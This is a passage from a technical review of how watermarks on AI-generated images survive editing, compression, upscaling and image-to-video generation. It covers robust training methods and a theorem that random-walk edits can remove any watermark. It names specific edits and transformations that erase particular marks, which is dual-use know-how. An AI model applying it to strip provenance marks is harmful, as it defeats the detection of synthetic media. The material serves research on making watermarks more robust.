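UltraEdit works with or without a mask, so it offers the closest comparison between local and global edits. Adding a mask raised detection from 7.5% to 99.6% for MBRS, from 51% to 99% for StegaStamp and from 43% to 77% for TrustMark.

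A detector can still find a watermark after an edit has erased part of it. Suppose the detector adds up the evidence for each bit over the whole picture and reads 99% of the bits correctly. If an edit replaces 40% of the area with unmarked pixels, the signal for each bit falls to 60% of its original strength, while the random variation from the picture stays about the same. Accuracy then falls from Φ(2.33), or 99%, to Φ(0.6 × 2.33), or 92%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a 100-bit payload, about 92 bits would be correct, and the detector needs only 66 for a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the edit replaced 60% of the area, about 82 bits would still be correct.

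This calculation assumes that the rest of the picture stays untouched. Some programs ensure this by pasting only the new region back into the original, but others save the editor's whole output, in which the background has also been through an autoencoder. *ReliaGuard* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by making 900 inpainting edits to 300 images with Stable Diffusion 2, using masks that covered between 3% and 35% of the picture, and saving each edit both ways.

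| Watermark | Bits correct, new region pasted back | Bits correct, whole output kept |
|---|---|---|
| EditGuard | 100% | 53% to 55% |
| StableGuard | 100% | 50% to 51% |
| Watermark Anything | 100% | 90% to 99% |
| GenPTW | 100% | 99% |

The ranges cover three image collections. For Watermark Anything, they exclude images from which the detector extracted no message, up to 18% of one collection. EditGuard and StableGuard lost their payloads although the requested edit was the same, so the light rebuilding of the background destroyed them. EditGuard's 1% in W-Bench suggests that Lu and colleagues also kept whole outputs. If so, the high survival of StegaStamp and MBRS in W-Bench means that these marks withstand both the autoencoder and the loss of a region.

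In-generation watermarks show a similar gap between local and global edits. Jia and colleagues report that Stable Signature's detector read 91% of the bits correctly after inpainting but only 56% after a prompt-based edit. With a 48-bit payload, 91% is about 44 bits, which is enough to detect the watermark even at a false positive rate of one in a million. For GenPTW, accuracy was 99% after inpainting and 97% after the prompt-based edit.

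### Instructions for the whole image

The type of edit also matters. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) used InstructPix2Pix to change the content, attributes, style or spatial arrangement of artworks, faces and pictures of objects. Averaged over the four types of edit, bit accuracy was 97% for Robust-Wide, a watermark trained with AI edits, 90% for VINE, 87% for TrustMark and 82% for Watermark Anything. Style changes did the most damage to three of the four watermarks, perhaps because a new style replaces texture everywhere. They left 73% of Watermark Anything's bits correct, or about 23 out of 32. That is right at the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so many individual images would probably fall below it.

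The ranking was very different for ordinary edits. Watermark Anything was almost unaffected by JPEG compression, blur, cropping and flipping. VINE can keep most of its watermark through an AI edit, but cropping and then resizing the image destroyed it, with only 50% of the bits read correctly. Robust-Wide's figure was only 54%. Cropping and resizing moves the remaining pattern and changes its scale, whereas many AI edits leave the composition in place.

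InstructPix2Pix dates from 2022, and newer editors can do much more damage to watermarks. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1 Kontext, a 2025 editor with 12 billion parameters. They gave it 30 test images for each combination of watermark and image collection, with two ordinary instructions per image. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

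| Watermark | Bedrooms | Churches | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 24% | 42% | 65% |
| TrustMark | 16% | 42% | 61% |
| SleeperMark | 18% | 34% | 75% |

In W-Bench, VINE's detection rate after InstructPix2Pix was 97% at a stricter false positive rate, although Lu and colleagues had also used that editor to train VINE. The two tests are not directly comparable. The bedroom and church images were only 256 by 256 pixels, and their instructions changed the type of scene, for example by turning a church into a gothic cathedral. The instructions for the varied scenes included lighting changes and small additions such as a butterfly, which probably explains part of the higher survival rate there, though between a quarter and two-fifths of those marks still disappeared.

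How often a watermark survives AI editing depends partly on the editor. The same three watermarks survived much more often with DiffusionCLIP, an older editor that needs separate training for each kind of change. At least 95% of the marks remained detectable in images of bedrooms and churches.

Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost marks by retraining the detectors of VINE and TrustMark on images edited with FLUX.1 Kontext. After training on up to 3,200 edits of bedroom images, the detectors found only 15% to 23% of the marks in other edits, about as many as before retraining. Wu and colleagues conclude that the editor had erased the information. That is plausible, but the training edits came from only 50 images and the detectors memorised them, so training on more varied images might recover some of the marks.

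Retraining the editor worked far better. Wu and colleagues trained it to keep the watermark readable while staying close to its usual output, and detection rose to 98–100%. The retrained editor seldom added a watermark to unmarked images, and it preserved random payloads that were not used in training. An editor can therefore make much the same edit without erasing the watermark. But retraining requires access to the watermark's detector, which many companies keep private, and Wu and colleagues retrained the editor separately for each watermark.

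There is less evidence on the newest commercial editors. *One Prompt Is Enough* (2026) tested six editing models on three watermarks and found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 2 disrupted the payloads most. However, it studied deliberate removal, so its results do not show how often editing erases a watermark by accident.

### Edits to initial-noise watermarks

Watermarks in the starting noise, except Tree-Ring, hold up better under ordinary editing. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight of these watermarks with five prompt-based editors. They generated images from 100 captions and made five kinds of edit to each, including swapping an object, changing the style and replacing the background. At moderate settings and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, Tree-Ring's detection rate was between 63% and 80%, depending on the editor. The other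 seven, which include Gaussian Shading and PRC, stayed between 98.6% and 100%.

PRC's high rate supports the view that its poor result under regeneration came partly from how that test counted detections. Lee and Cho used a detection score and did not require the full message. Their thresholds were somewhat lenient, since PRC's real false positive rate averaged 3.4% on unmarked images that were not used to choose the threshold. However, resetting the thresholds with 600 unmarked images instead of 100 changed the average detection rates at these settings by at most about four percentage points.

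An edit can weaken a watermark even when the detection rate stays near 100%. Lee and Cho therefore measured the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked images, divided by the typical spread of the scores. One edit shrank this gap to 56–70% of its original size for the six watermarks with usable figures. The damage showed in detection rates when they applied one of seven further changes, such as blur or JPEG compression, to the edited image. PRC's average detection rate fell to 80–93% and Tree-Ring's to 36–47%, while Gaussian Shading's stayed above 99%.

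Repeated editing can also weaken or erase a watermark. Over a chain of five edits, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks remained fully detectable. Tang and Bharati also found that post-hoc watermarks weakened gradually over four successive edits. A picture edited by several people in turn is therefore more likely to lose its watermark than a test of a single edit suggests.

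### Compression and upscaling

Learned compression erases many faint watermarks but not strong ones. In earlier tests, StegaStamp survived it almost completely, while results for newer watermarks varied widely. In *ONRW*, bit accuracy for DwtDct, RivaGAN and HiDDeN (an early neural watermark) fell below 70% even at mild compression. The user may see little difference between the compressed image and an ordinary saved copy.

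These results come from research compressors, many of them several years old. Fernandez used designs from 2018 to 2022. Two of Lee and Cho's seven further changes were learned compressors, but their main results average these with the rest. There appear to be no published detection rates for JPEG AI, the international standard for image compression with neural networks. Its effect could differ from that of the older compressors, since small changes in what a compressor discards can affect whether a faint mark survives.

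There also appear to be no published measurements of how often watermarks survive AI upscaling, although many people routinely upscale generated images. An upscaler has to preserve the broad light and dark areas of its input, so a strong low-frequency mark should have a good chance of surviving. A mark in fine texture is at greater risk.

### From a still image to a video

Turning an image into a video was the most destructive edit in W-Bench for most of the watermarks that survived other edits. Lu and colleagues checked every other frame from the fifth to the nineteenth, and no watermark was detectable in more than 40% of them. Stable Video Diffusion weakened patterns at nearly all frequencies, even low ones. Lu and colleagues suggest this happens because object and camera movement changes the image's layout.

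A second generator, MAGE+, gave very different results. Lu and colleagues used it to make ten-frame clips from 1,000 marked images of simple scenes. At the same false positive rate, VINE was detectable in 91% of the frames they checked, and StegaStamp and TrustMark in 89%. DwtDct, which had failed almost completely in every other category, was detectable in 29%. MAGE+ probably copies much more of the original picture into each frame. Detection declined over the clip, with VINE falling from 93% in the second frame to 89% in the tenth.

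Someone checking a clip can test many frames, so the clip may still be traceable even if the detection rate per frame is low. But each extra frame adds another chance of a false positive, and detection may fail on all of a clip's frames at once. *WaTeRFlow*, which proposes a watermark for images that are later turned into video, notes that earlier image watermarks rarely accounted for this use. Its tests cover Stable Video Diffusion and CogVideoX, and it says accuracy may drop when a generator substantially changes the first frame.

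## Training a watermark to survive regeneration

VINE survived regeneration and whole-image editing more often than any other watermark in W-Bench, largely because Lu and colleagues trained it with AI editing in mind. Designers had long trained watermarks to withstand ordinary damage such as JPEG compression. Training them against a diffusion model is much harder, and the workarounds differ in how effective they are and how much they degrade the image.

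### The training loop

Robust training repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. The embedder adds a mark to an image.
2. The program alters the marked image with a transformation picked at random from a chosen set, such as JPEG compression, cropping or blur.
3. The detector reads the altered image.
4. The program compares the detector's answer with the correct one and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the error.

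Over time the detector gets better at recognising damaged marks, and the embedder shifts the mark to wherever the damage is smallest. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as finding the embedder f and the detector g that minimise

the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

- x is an image and f(x) is its marked version.
- τ (tau) is the transformation. The average runs over images and over transformations, each weighted by how often the designer expects it.
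- g answers +1 for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked".
- ℓ is a penalty that grows as the detector's answer gets further from the correct one.
- d measures the visible difference between two images, and ε is the largest difference allowed. (In the removal theorem, ε stood for the false positive rate.)

The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. Unmarked images go through the same transformations, so the detector can't treat signs of damage as a watermark. For a payload c, the penalty becomes ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c), which grows with the number of wrong bits.

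A watermark can have a high average detection rate and still fail completely against one transformation. Suppose the set contains ten equally likely transformations, and the detector finds every mark after nine of them and none after the tenth. The average detection rate is 90%, but anyone can evade detection by applying the tenth. More training may not fix this, because surviving the tenth might require a stronger mark than the cap on visible change allows.

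A worst-case objective replaces the average over τ with a maximum, so only the most damaging transformation counts for each image. The program then has to search for that transformation during training, an approach called adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues describe the problem as largely unsolved. For SynthID, they found it sufficient to train against attackers with limited computing power and little information about the system.

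### Why diffusion is hard to include

To adjust the embedder, the training program calculates how a slight change in the mark would have changed the detector's output. It does this backwards, from the detector through the transformation to the embedder, using stored intermediate results. Blur is a single simple operation, but a diffusion editor runs a large network many times, 50 in most of the W-Bench edits, and storing the intermediate results of every run can take more memory than a graphics processor has.

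The training signal can also fade as it passes back through the denoising steps. Denoising tends to remove small patterns that do not belong in a natural picture, so a slight change in the watermark may hardly affect the final image. If each step preserved 90% of the effect, for example, only about 0.5% would remain after 50 steps.

Closed services pose a further problem. *JIGMARK* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which let users upload a picture and download an edited version but gave them no access to the network that made the edit.

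### Blur as a stand-in

Lu and colleagues looked for an operation that takes little compute and damages a watermark the way an AI editor does. Their tests with ring-shaped patterns had shown that generative editing mostly erases fine detail and keeps coarse structure. They suggest that text-to-image models learn mainly the overall content and structure that a caption describes, and smooth out finer patterns.

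Some kinds of blur have a similar effect, so Lu and colleagues added five blurs to VINE's training set, alongside JPEG compression, several kinds of noise and changes in colour and brightness. In their tests of existing watermarks, the ones that withstood Gaussian blur well also withstood editing, which supports this choice.

A mark in the coarse variation of an image is harder to hide than one in the fine detail. To help hide it, the embedder is built from SDXL-Turbo, a single-step image generator. The embedder takes an image and a 100-bit payload and redraws the image with the mark in it. Extra connections carry detail from the original past the autoencoder, which would otherwise lose some of it.

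The last stage of training included a diffusion editor, InstructPix2Pix. Lu and colleagues ran the editor normally, then passed the detector's correction back to the embedder as if the editor had changed nothing. This method, called a straight-through estimator, failed when they used it from the start of training but worked once the mark could already survive some editing, probably because the assumption that the editor changes nothing was then closer to the truth.

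The table shows what each part contributed, measured by detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Regeneration here means adding noise and removing it again.

| Embedder | Training set | PSNR | Regeneration | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary damage | 38.2 dB | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| Small network | Ordinary damage and blur | 35.9 dB | 87% | 81% | 62% |
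| Small network | Ordinary damage, blur and InstructPix2Pix | 31.2 dB | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| SDXL-Turbo | Ordinary damage and blur | 40.5 dB | 91% | 96% | 81% |
| SDXL-Turbo | Ordinary damage, blur and InstructPix2Pix | 37.3 dB | 99.7% | 97% | 87% |

Adding blur to the small network's training raised detection after regeneration by 32 percentage points and increased the typical pixel error from 1.2% to 1.6%. Adding InstructPix2Pix to the training raised the error to 2.7%. The SDXL-Turbo embedder cut the error to 1.4% and slightly improved detection. The generator's earlier training on pictures seems to help mainly with image quality, because the same network trained from random starting values produced watermarks that survived about as well, but its image quality reached only 35.2 dB.

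VINE's detector found every watermark before the images were edited. Because its embedder is larger, VINE uses about 5 GB of graphics memory, compared with 2 GB for StegaStamp, but it still takes less than a tenth of a second per image.

### Working back through the last steps

In *Robust-Wide*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) included InstructPix2Pix in the training loop from the start. They ran all 20 of its steps but backpropagated through only the last few, since their GPU had enough memory for only three.

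Working back through only the last three steps can be enough because InstructPix2Pix receives the marked picture as a guide at every step, so even the last steps link the mark directly to the result. Ordinary regeneration uses the picture only at the beginning, so working back through the last three steps would never reach it, and the embedder would receive no correction.

Robust-Wide carries 64 bits. On 1,200 test images, the detector read every bit correctly before editing and 97% of bits after editing with InstructPix2Pix. When the watermark was trained without the editor, accuracy after editing was 50%, no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues did not report detection rates, but matching 45 of the 64 bits (70%) is enough for a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the detector should easily detect the watermark in most of the edited images. After light regeneration with Stable Diffusion,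 which was not used in training, 96% of the bits were correct.

This robustness lowered the PSNR from 55.4 dB to 41.9 dB, making the typical pixel error nearly five times as large. That error, 0.8%, is still smaller than VINE's. Training also failed unless it included unedited marked pictures alongside the edited ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that a detector trained only on heavily changed images cannot locate the mark.

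Hu and colleagues compared Robust-Wide with seven earlier watermarks. After editing, SepMark's detector read 72% of its bits correctly, and the other six read between 50% and about 60%. Some of these watermarks did much better in W-Bench. The MBRS detector read only 53% of its bits in Hu and colleagues' test, but it found 84% of marks after the same editor in W-Bench. Their version of MBRS carried 256 bits at 44 dB, whereas the W-Bench version carried 30 bits at 27 dB. A small payload and a strong mark can therefore achieve much of what robust training does, but the mark is easier to see.

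### Training on finished edits

JigMark needs only pictures from before and after an edit, so it can also learn from closed services. For each training image, the program makes a marked copy and runs both versions through the editor. The detector gives every picture a score between 0 and 1, and training pushes the scores of marked and unmarked pictures apart:

penalty = log(1 + e^((λ − s₊)/T)) + log(1 + e^((s₋ − λ)/T))

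Here s₊ is the score of a marked picture, s₋ is the score of an unmarked one, and λ is the boundary between them. T controls how strongly training concentrates on scores near the boundary.

The detector learns from both edited and unedited images, but the embedder is adjusted using only unedited watermarked images, so no correction passes back through the editor. The embedder can still become more robust indirectly, because the detector comes to rely on features that survive editing, and the embedder must produce those features to get a high score.

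JigMark has a secret key instead of a payload. The program cuts the image into 16 tiles, shuffles them, adds the mark and puts the tiles back in order. The detector finds the mark only if it shuffles the tiles the same way. There are about 21 trillion possible orders, equivalent to a 44-bit key.

Pan and colleagues trained the JigMark watermark with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and rebuilds it to match a text prompt. After such edits, JigMark's detector found 94.5% of its marks at a false positive rate of 1%. Tree-Ring's detector found 14%, and those for Stable Signature, HiDDeN and DwtDctSVD found no more than 2%. Plain regeneration, which closely resembles SDEdit, removed only 3% of JigMark's marks. After JPEG compression alone, JigMark's detector found 99%.

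These results cover only moderate edits. Pan and colleagues trained a network on human rankings of how much pictures had changed, then used it to select the test images. Two further rounds of SDEdit cut detection from 94.5% to 19%, although by then the pictures had changed beyond the main test's limit.

JigMark's PSNR of 30.1 dB is low, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3%. HiDDeN and DwtDctSVD had slightly higher PSNRs in the same comparison but did worse on a measure designed to match human perception. Training JigMark took about 1,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor because the program had to run the diffusion editor repeatedly to make examples.

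### Embedding through diffusion

*ONRW* uses diffusion to add the watermark instead of placing a diffusion editor between the embedder and detector. It inverts a finished image to estimate its starting noise, then adjusts that noise until the image generated from it carries a readable 48-bit payload. The idea is that denoising removes fragile patterns, so a watermark that survives it should also survive later damage.

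The program adjusts the noise separately for each image over 120 rounds, which takes about a minute. Between rounds it applies cropping, rotation, resizing, brightness changes or JPEG compression, but no regeneration. The detector read 99% of the bits correctly from untouched images and averaged 96% across the ordinary tests, compared with 86% for Stable Signature.

Regeneration significantly reduced bit accuracy, but *ONRW* reports scoring 12 percentage points higher than Stable Signature, 11 higher than SSL and 5 higher than HiDDeN. If Stable Signature read 58% of its bits correctly, as in the *Gaussian Shannon* comparison, ONRW would reach about 70%. With a 48-bit payload, 33 bits (69%) must match for a false positive rate of 1%, so many images would still fall below the threshold. ONRW's bit accuracy was 61% after images passed through one learned compressor.

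The gain may be so small because ONRW does not retrain its detector, a HiDDeN network of the same kind as Stable Signature's. The diffusion process therefore has to produce patterns that this detector can already detect, even if other patterns would survive regeneration better.

ONRW's marked images had a PSNR of only 27.1 dB, a typical pixel error of 4.4%. Most of this loss comes from inverting and rebuilding the picture, which gave 26.5 dB even without a mark. Limiting the mark to the main objects helps preserve the rest of the picture. In a separate test, marking the whole picture gave almost perfect bit accuracy on average but a PSNR of only 22.3 dB.

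PECCAVI, a 2026 watermark, also concentrates its mark in regions that tend to stay stable. Jia and colleagues report a detection probability of 85% to 90% for PECCAVI, compared with 56% to 63% for Watermark Anything, after visual paraphrasing, a form of regeneration guided by a description of the picture. But PECCAVI's PSNR was about 30 dB, compared with 46 dB for Watermark Anything, so its stronger mark may account for part of the difference.

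### Familiar and unfamiliar editors

A watermark that survives the editor used in training may have adapted only to that editor, so the table separates those results from tests on other editors. VINE's figures are detection rates at 0.1% false positives, JigMark's are detection rates at 1% false positives, and Robust-Wide's are bit accuracies. Because the measures differ, figures are comparable only within a row.

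| Watermark | Editor used in training | Other editors |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | InstructPix2Pix 97% | MagicBrush 95%, UltraEdit 87%, Stable Video Diffusion 36% |
| Robust-Wide | InstructPix2Pix 97% | ControlNet-InstructPix2Pix 99%, MagicBrush 91% |
| JigMark | SDEdit 94.5% | InstructPix2Pix 95%, Zero 1-to-3 88%, inpainting 87%, DALL·E 2 72% |

Much of the robustness carries over to these editors, but some of them are closely related to InstructPix2Pix. MagicBrush is a retrained version of it, and ControlNet-InstructPix2Pix was trained on the same examples. Both belong to the Stable Diffusion family, so Robust-Wide's results provide little evidence about editors outside that family. JigMark's results also changed little across seven versions of Stable Diffusion.

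VINE's lower detection rate after UltraEdit is evidently due to the editor itself rather than to VINE's lack of training on it. The version trained on blur alone, with neither editor, showed a wider gap, with detection rates of 96% after InstructPix2Pix and 81% after UltraEdit. Adding InstructPix2Pix to the training raised detection by six percentage points after UltraEdit and nine after regeneration, although neither was used in training. Detection after InstructPix2Pix rose by only one point because there was little room left to improve.

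Diffusion editors tend to preserve an image's lower frequencies, which helps explain why a watermark that survives one editor has a good chance of surviving another. Robust-Wide's mark ended up mainly in the low and lower-middle frequencies, although its training included no blur, and JigMark's also consists of low-frequency noise. But low frequencies alone aren't enough. Hu and colleagues found that RivaGAN and the older DwtDct also alter mainly low frequencies, yet both failed after editing.

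Blur approximates image-to-video generation poorly because it mainly weakens fine patterns, while image-to-video generation also weakens coarse ones. This is consistent with VINE's low detection rate after regeneration with Stable Video Diffusion. Newer image editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext can weaken watermarks similarly.

JigMark did worst with editors based on generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator that makes an image in one pass instead of removing noise step by step. Pan and colleagues tested four of these editors, and detection averaged 18%, though JigMark still did better than the watermarks they compared it with.

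A watermarking model can be retrained on images from an editor that disrupts its watermarks. Pan and colleagues briefly retrained JigMark on pictures edited by DALL·E 2, at a cost of $96, and detection after DALL·E 2 editing rose from 72% to 82%.

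## Why no list of training transformations is complete

Retraining JigMark on DALL·E 2 edits made it more robust to that editor, but other companies will release new ones. Designers can keep adding transformations to the training set, but there are four reasons, of quite different strength, to doubt that it will ever cover everything. Training only limits the average error over the transformations in the set, a published image cannot receive a new mark, a faint mark has limited strength to spread over many kinds of damage, and removal is provably always possible under certain assumptions.

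### Changes outside the training set

A low average error limits failures within the training set. If the detector misses 1% of marks on average, transformations that erase at least half the marks can make up no more than 2% of the set, because 2% × 50% is 1%. A transformation outside the set has zero weight in the average, so the average doesn't limit its error rate.

Many watermarks survive severe damage of one kind but fail after milder changes of another. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common transformations to 10,000 photographs and had human raters check that the altered pictures still showed the same content. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tests used the most severe settings for noise and quality loss, and random strengths within the permitted range for spatial changes such as rotation.

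| Watermark | Severe noise | Severe quality loss | Spatial changes of random strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 100% | 100% | 25–26% |
| TrustMark-Q | 99.99% | 99.99% | 41% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 98% | 99.98% | 67–68% |
| Watermark Anything | 100% | 99% | 84% |

*MT-Mark* (2025), which proposes its own watermark, reports tests of the MBRS detector. The detector read every bit correctly after cropping and after elastic distortion, which bends the picture unevenly. After a mirror flip, it read only 50% of them correctly, no better than guessing. A person would recognise the flipped picture at once, but the detector had been trained to find its pattern in a particular arrangement.

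Even a barely visible change may defeat a watermark. Bulychev and colleagues found that adding a second faint watermark over the first could cut detection of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal to almost zero, with less than half the visual damage of the strongest regeneration treatments they tested. Hand-designed watermarks can have similar weaknesses. Abud and colleagues cite a finding by Shamshad and colleagues that shifting an image by several pixels can remove Tree-Ring's watermark.

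However, watermarks often survive changes that were absent from their training. VINE and JigMark both withstood several editors that they were not trained on. *CASIAL* (2026) reports accuracies of 98.4% to 100% on five effects not used in training, including imitations of crayon, film and sketch. ChunkySeal, an earlier watermark, averaged 98.3% on the same effects, so these effects may not have been very hard to withstand.

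Designers can also train watermarks to survive unfamiliar distortions. In *Meta-FC* (2026), each round of training treats some distortions as known and holds others back as "unknown", which favours watermarks whose robustness to one group extends to the other. The method made several watermarking models more robust to distortions absent from their training. But the held-back distortions still come from a list that someone wrote, and the changes made by a new editing tool may resemble none of them.

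The argument from averages therefore shows that a mark isn't guaranteed to survive a new editor, though it may still do so. Its chances depend on how closely the editor's changes resemble those used in training, and only a test can show how well it survives.

### A fixed mark and an updatable detector

A company can replace its detector at any time, but it cannot change the mark in images that people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues therefore define a watermark's version by its embedder. They expect several versions to be in use at once, because images with the older mark remain in circulation after each improvement to the embedder. The company then has to keep detecting every version, which requires more computing, complicates decisions and can preserve old weaknesses.

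A new detector helps only if the edited picture still contains a usable signal. Suppose that an editor processes a collection of marked images and a collection of unmarked ones. For any detector, however well trained:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + D

D is the total variation distance between the two edited collections. It is 0 when they are statistically identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If D is 0, even the best detector flags marked images no more often than unmarked ones. If D is large and the current detector fails, retraining it may recover many marks.

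D is hard to measure for images, so a failed attempt at retraining, such as Wu and colleagues' attempt with FLUX.1 Kontext, is suggestive but not conclusive.

Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, studied watermarks that divide an image into blocks and store part of the payload in each. They kept the embedder fixed and trained only the detector, which reads the mark. Training it on images damaged by video compression made its readings worse, even at the compression settings used in training. They conclude that further training of the detector cannot remove the limits they found, because the damage happens before the detector receives the image. The study covers one class of designs and does not measure regeneration, but it shows that retraining a detector can fail even against a type of damage included in the training.

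Bistroń and Piotrowski point out that regeneration becomes more powerful as generative models improve, even if the person using it makes no extra effort. Ordinary damage, such as JPEG compression at a given setting, will have the same effect in ten years as it does now.

A company can partly protect itself by keeping a fingerprint of each picture it generates, a short numerical summary that does not depend on the watermark. Gowal and colleagues explored searching a database of these fingerprints for close matches. The search tends to produce false matches, whereas a watermark detector tends to miss watermarks, so the two methods complement each other. But false matches increase as the database grows, and storage costs may force the company to delete older fingerprints.

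Nobody can strengthen the mark in a picture that is already in circulation, so the argument from timing is a strong one. But that does not mean future editors will erase today's marks. A mark could last a long time if it is in a part of the picture that editors have good reason to preserve.

### A limited budget

A faint watermark can change an image only slightly, and different kinds of damage erase different parts of that change. Suppose a designer faces k kinds of damage, each of which leaves a separate part of the mark intact and erases the rest. If the designer divides the mark's energy equally among those parts, the detection rate after any one kind of damage, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, is:

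Φ(s/√k − 3.09)

Here s is the signal that would remain if the whole mark were in the surviving part, measured in standard deviations of the detector's score. With s = 6, the detector finds 99.8% of marks when they must withstand one kind of damage, 88% when they must withstand two and 46% when they must withstand four. Restoring 99.8% detection against four kinds would require a mark twice as large, which lowers PSNR by 6 dB.

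The cost is much lower when the surviving parts overlap, as they do for blur and many AI edits.

Geometric changes have less in common with AI edits than some other changes do. VINE withstood many AI edits but not cropping and resizing, while Watermark Anything had nearly the opposite strengths. These results cover only two designs, and a single design might still combine both strengths.

A longer payload makes the conflict worse for watermarks that use a grid of blocks. In a 512 by 512 picture, 64 bits fit in blocks 64 pixels wide, but 16,384 bits require blocks only four pixels wide, so a shift of four pixels moves every bit into the next block. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that smaller blocks also push the payload into higher frequencies, which compression removes. They add that the strongest reported resistance to geometric changes comes from watermarks that carry no message.

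Researchers faced similar conflicts when trying to make image classifiers withstand tiny changes designed to mislead them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved, for a simplified classification task, that resistance to some kinds of change necessarily reduces resistance to others. Maini and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to withstand several kinds at once. Gowal and colleagues cite both papers on the difficulty of covering a wide range of threats, and say that making a watermark resist more of them either reduces its performance or makes it more visible.

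The classifier proof does not apply directly to watermarks, because a watermark designer can change the image as well as the network that reads it. Better designs can also reduce the conflict. In Google's own tests, the SynthID-O detector found more than 99.9% of marks after severe noise, quality loss and spatial changes, with fewer visible flaws than the other watermarks. The limited budget explains why broad robustness is hard to achieve, but there is no proof that present designs have reached the limit.

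### The theorem in "Watermarks in the Sand"

A more general argument comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it only withstands a specified set of changes. Robust training against a list aims at the weak kind. Their theorem states that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

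- The attacker has a judge of quality, which scores how well an image answers the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one.

The attacker does not need the secret key, the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The theorem covers text as well as images.

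Starting from the marked lighthouse picture, a program makes a small random change, such as redrawing part of a cloud, and the judge scores the result. If the new picture is at least as good as the original, the program keeps it and makes another change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries again. The sequence of accepted pictures is a random walk through all the good answers to the prompt.

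At first, each picture closely resembles the marked one. After enough steps, the probability of reaching any particular picture hardly depends on where the walk began. Neither the random changes nor the judge uses the secret key, so the final picture is almost independent of the key. The detector will therefore flag it at about the false positive rate for unmarked pictures.

In the simplest case, where every change preserves quality, the chance of removal is at least:

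(1 − f) × (1 − e)

Here f is the false positive rate and e measures how much the walk's position still depends on its starting point. If only a share p of changes preserves quality, the program needs about 1/p times as many attempts. The main theorem guarantees success only about half the time, because it assumes only that the walk works for pictures of at least median quality. A version with broader assumptions brings the chance of success close to 1 − f.

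A watermark also needs a prompt to have several good answers, since it has to pick some and avoid others. If a prompt allows only one good answer, the attacker has no other to switch to, but the generator can't embed a mark either. Zhang and colleagues therefore believe that their second assumption will usually hold wherever watermarking is possible.

They also expect improvements in models to help attackers more than defenders. A very capable generator could be asked for a lighthouse picture that also meets an arbitrary mathematical condition, chosen so that only one good picture satisfies it. The generator would then have no freedom to place a mark. Models in 2023 could not follow such instructions, so they proposed this as a thought experiment and did not test it.

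### Experiments on text and images

Zhang and colleagues tested the random walk on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. For the images, a weaker generator redrew small patches and a model trained on human preferences scored the results. The average p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match the watermark at least as well by chance, rose from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older frequency-based watermark used with Stable Diffusion. A detector with a 1% false positive rate requires a p-value below 0.01, so a typical image would no longer count as marked, although some individual images still might.

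GPT-4 compared the pictures before and after and rated the altered ones slightly lower, with averages of −0.09 and −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no strong preference. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the generator that redrew the patches was not much weaker than the one that made the pictures. Both watermarks also usually fail after ordinary regeneration. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about StegaStamp or a robust initial-noise watermark.

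### How practical the random walk is

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the walk will be short. Its length grows with 1/(1 − g), where g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the walk becomes independent of its starting point. This factor is 100 when g is 0.99 and a million when g is 0.999999. There are far too many possible pictures for anyone to calculate g directly.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions on text. They took two answers to the same prompt, made up to 1,000 small edits to one, and asked language models which answer the edited text had come from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests. The edits had therefore left traces of the original answer, which the proof requires them to erase.

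Yet the walks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, even though every text could still be traced to its starting answer. The theorem guarantees removal once a walk has lost all trace of that answer, but removal can happen earlier. If walks lose that trace slowly, this undermines the guarantee but doesn't show that the watermark is safe.

The quality judges were unreliable too. The best, a retrained GPT-4o, scored 77% on a combined measure of how well it agreed with people about whether an edit had preserved quality. Volunteers who reviewed the texts that had lost their watermarks found that about 60% had become worse, which reduced the estimated success rate from 26% to about 10%. The judges were models from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

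Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can always lead from one good answer to another. Such edits could not easily turn a story like *Star Wars* into one like *The Lord of the Rings* without producing a muddled mixture along the way. If a judge rejects every muddled version, the good answers fall into separate groups, and small edits cannot move from one group to another, though larger edits might. The same could happen with images, but this study tested only three text watermarks.

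The theorem is a strong result about what is possible but a much weaker forecast of what people will do. Someone who wants a sharper sky makes one edit and stops, and the theorem does not imply that this edit will remove the mark. It also does not imply that removing the mark deliberately will take little effort.

### Features that every faithful copy keeps

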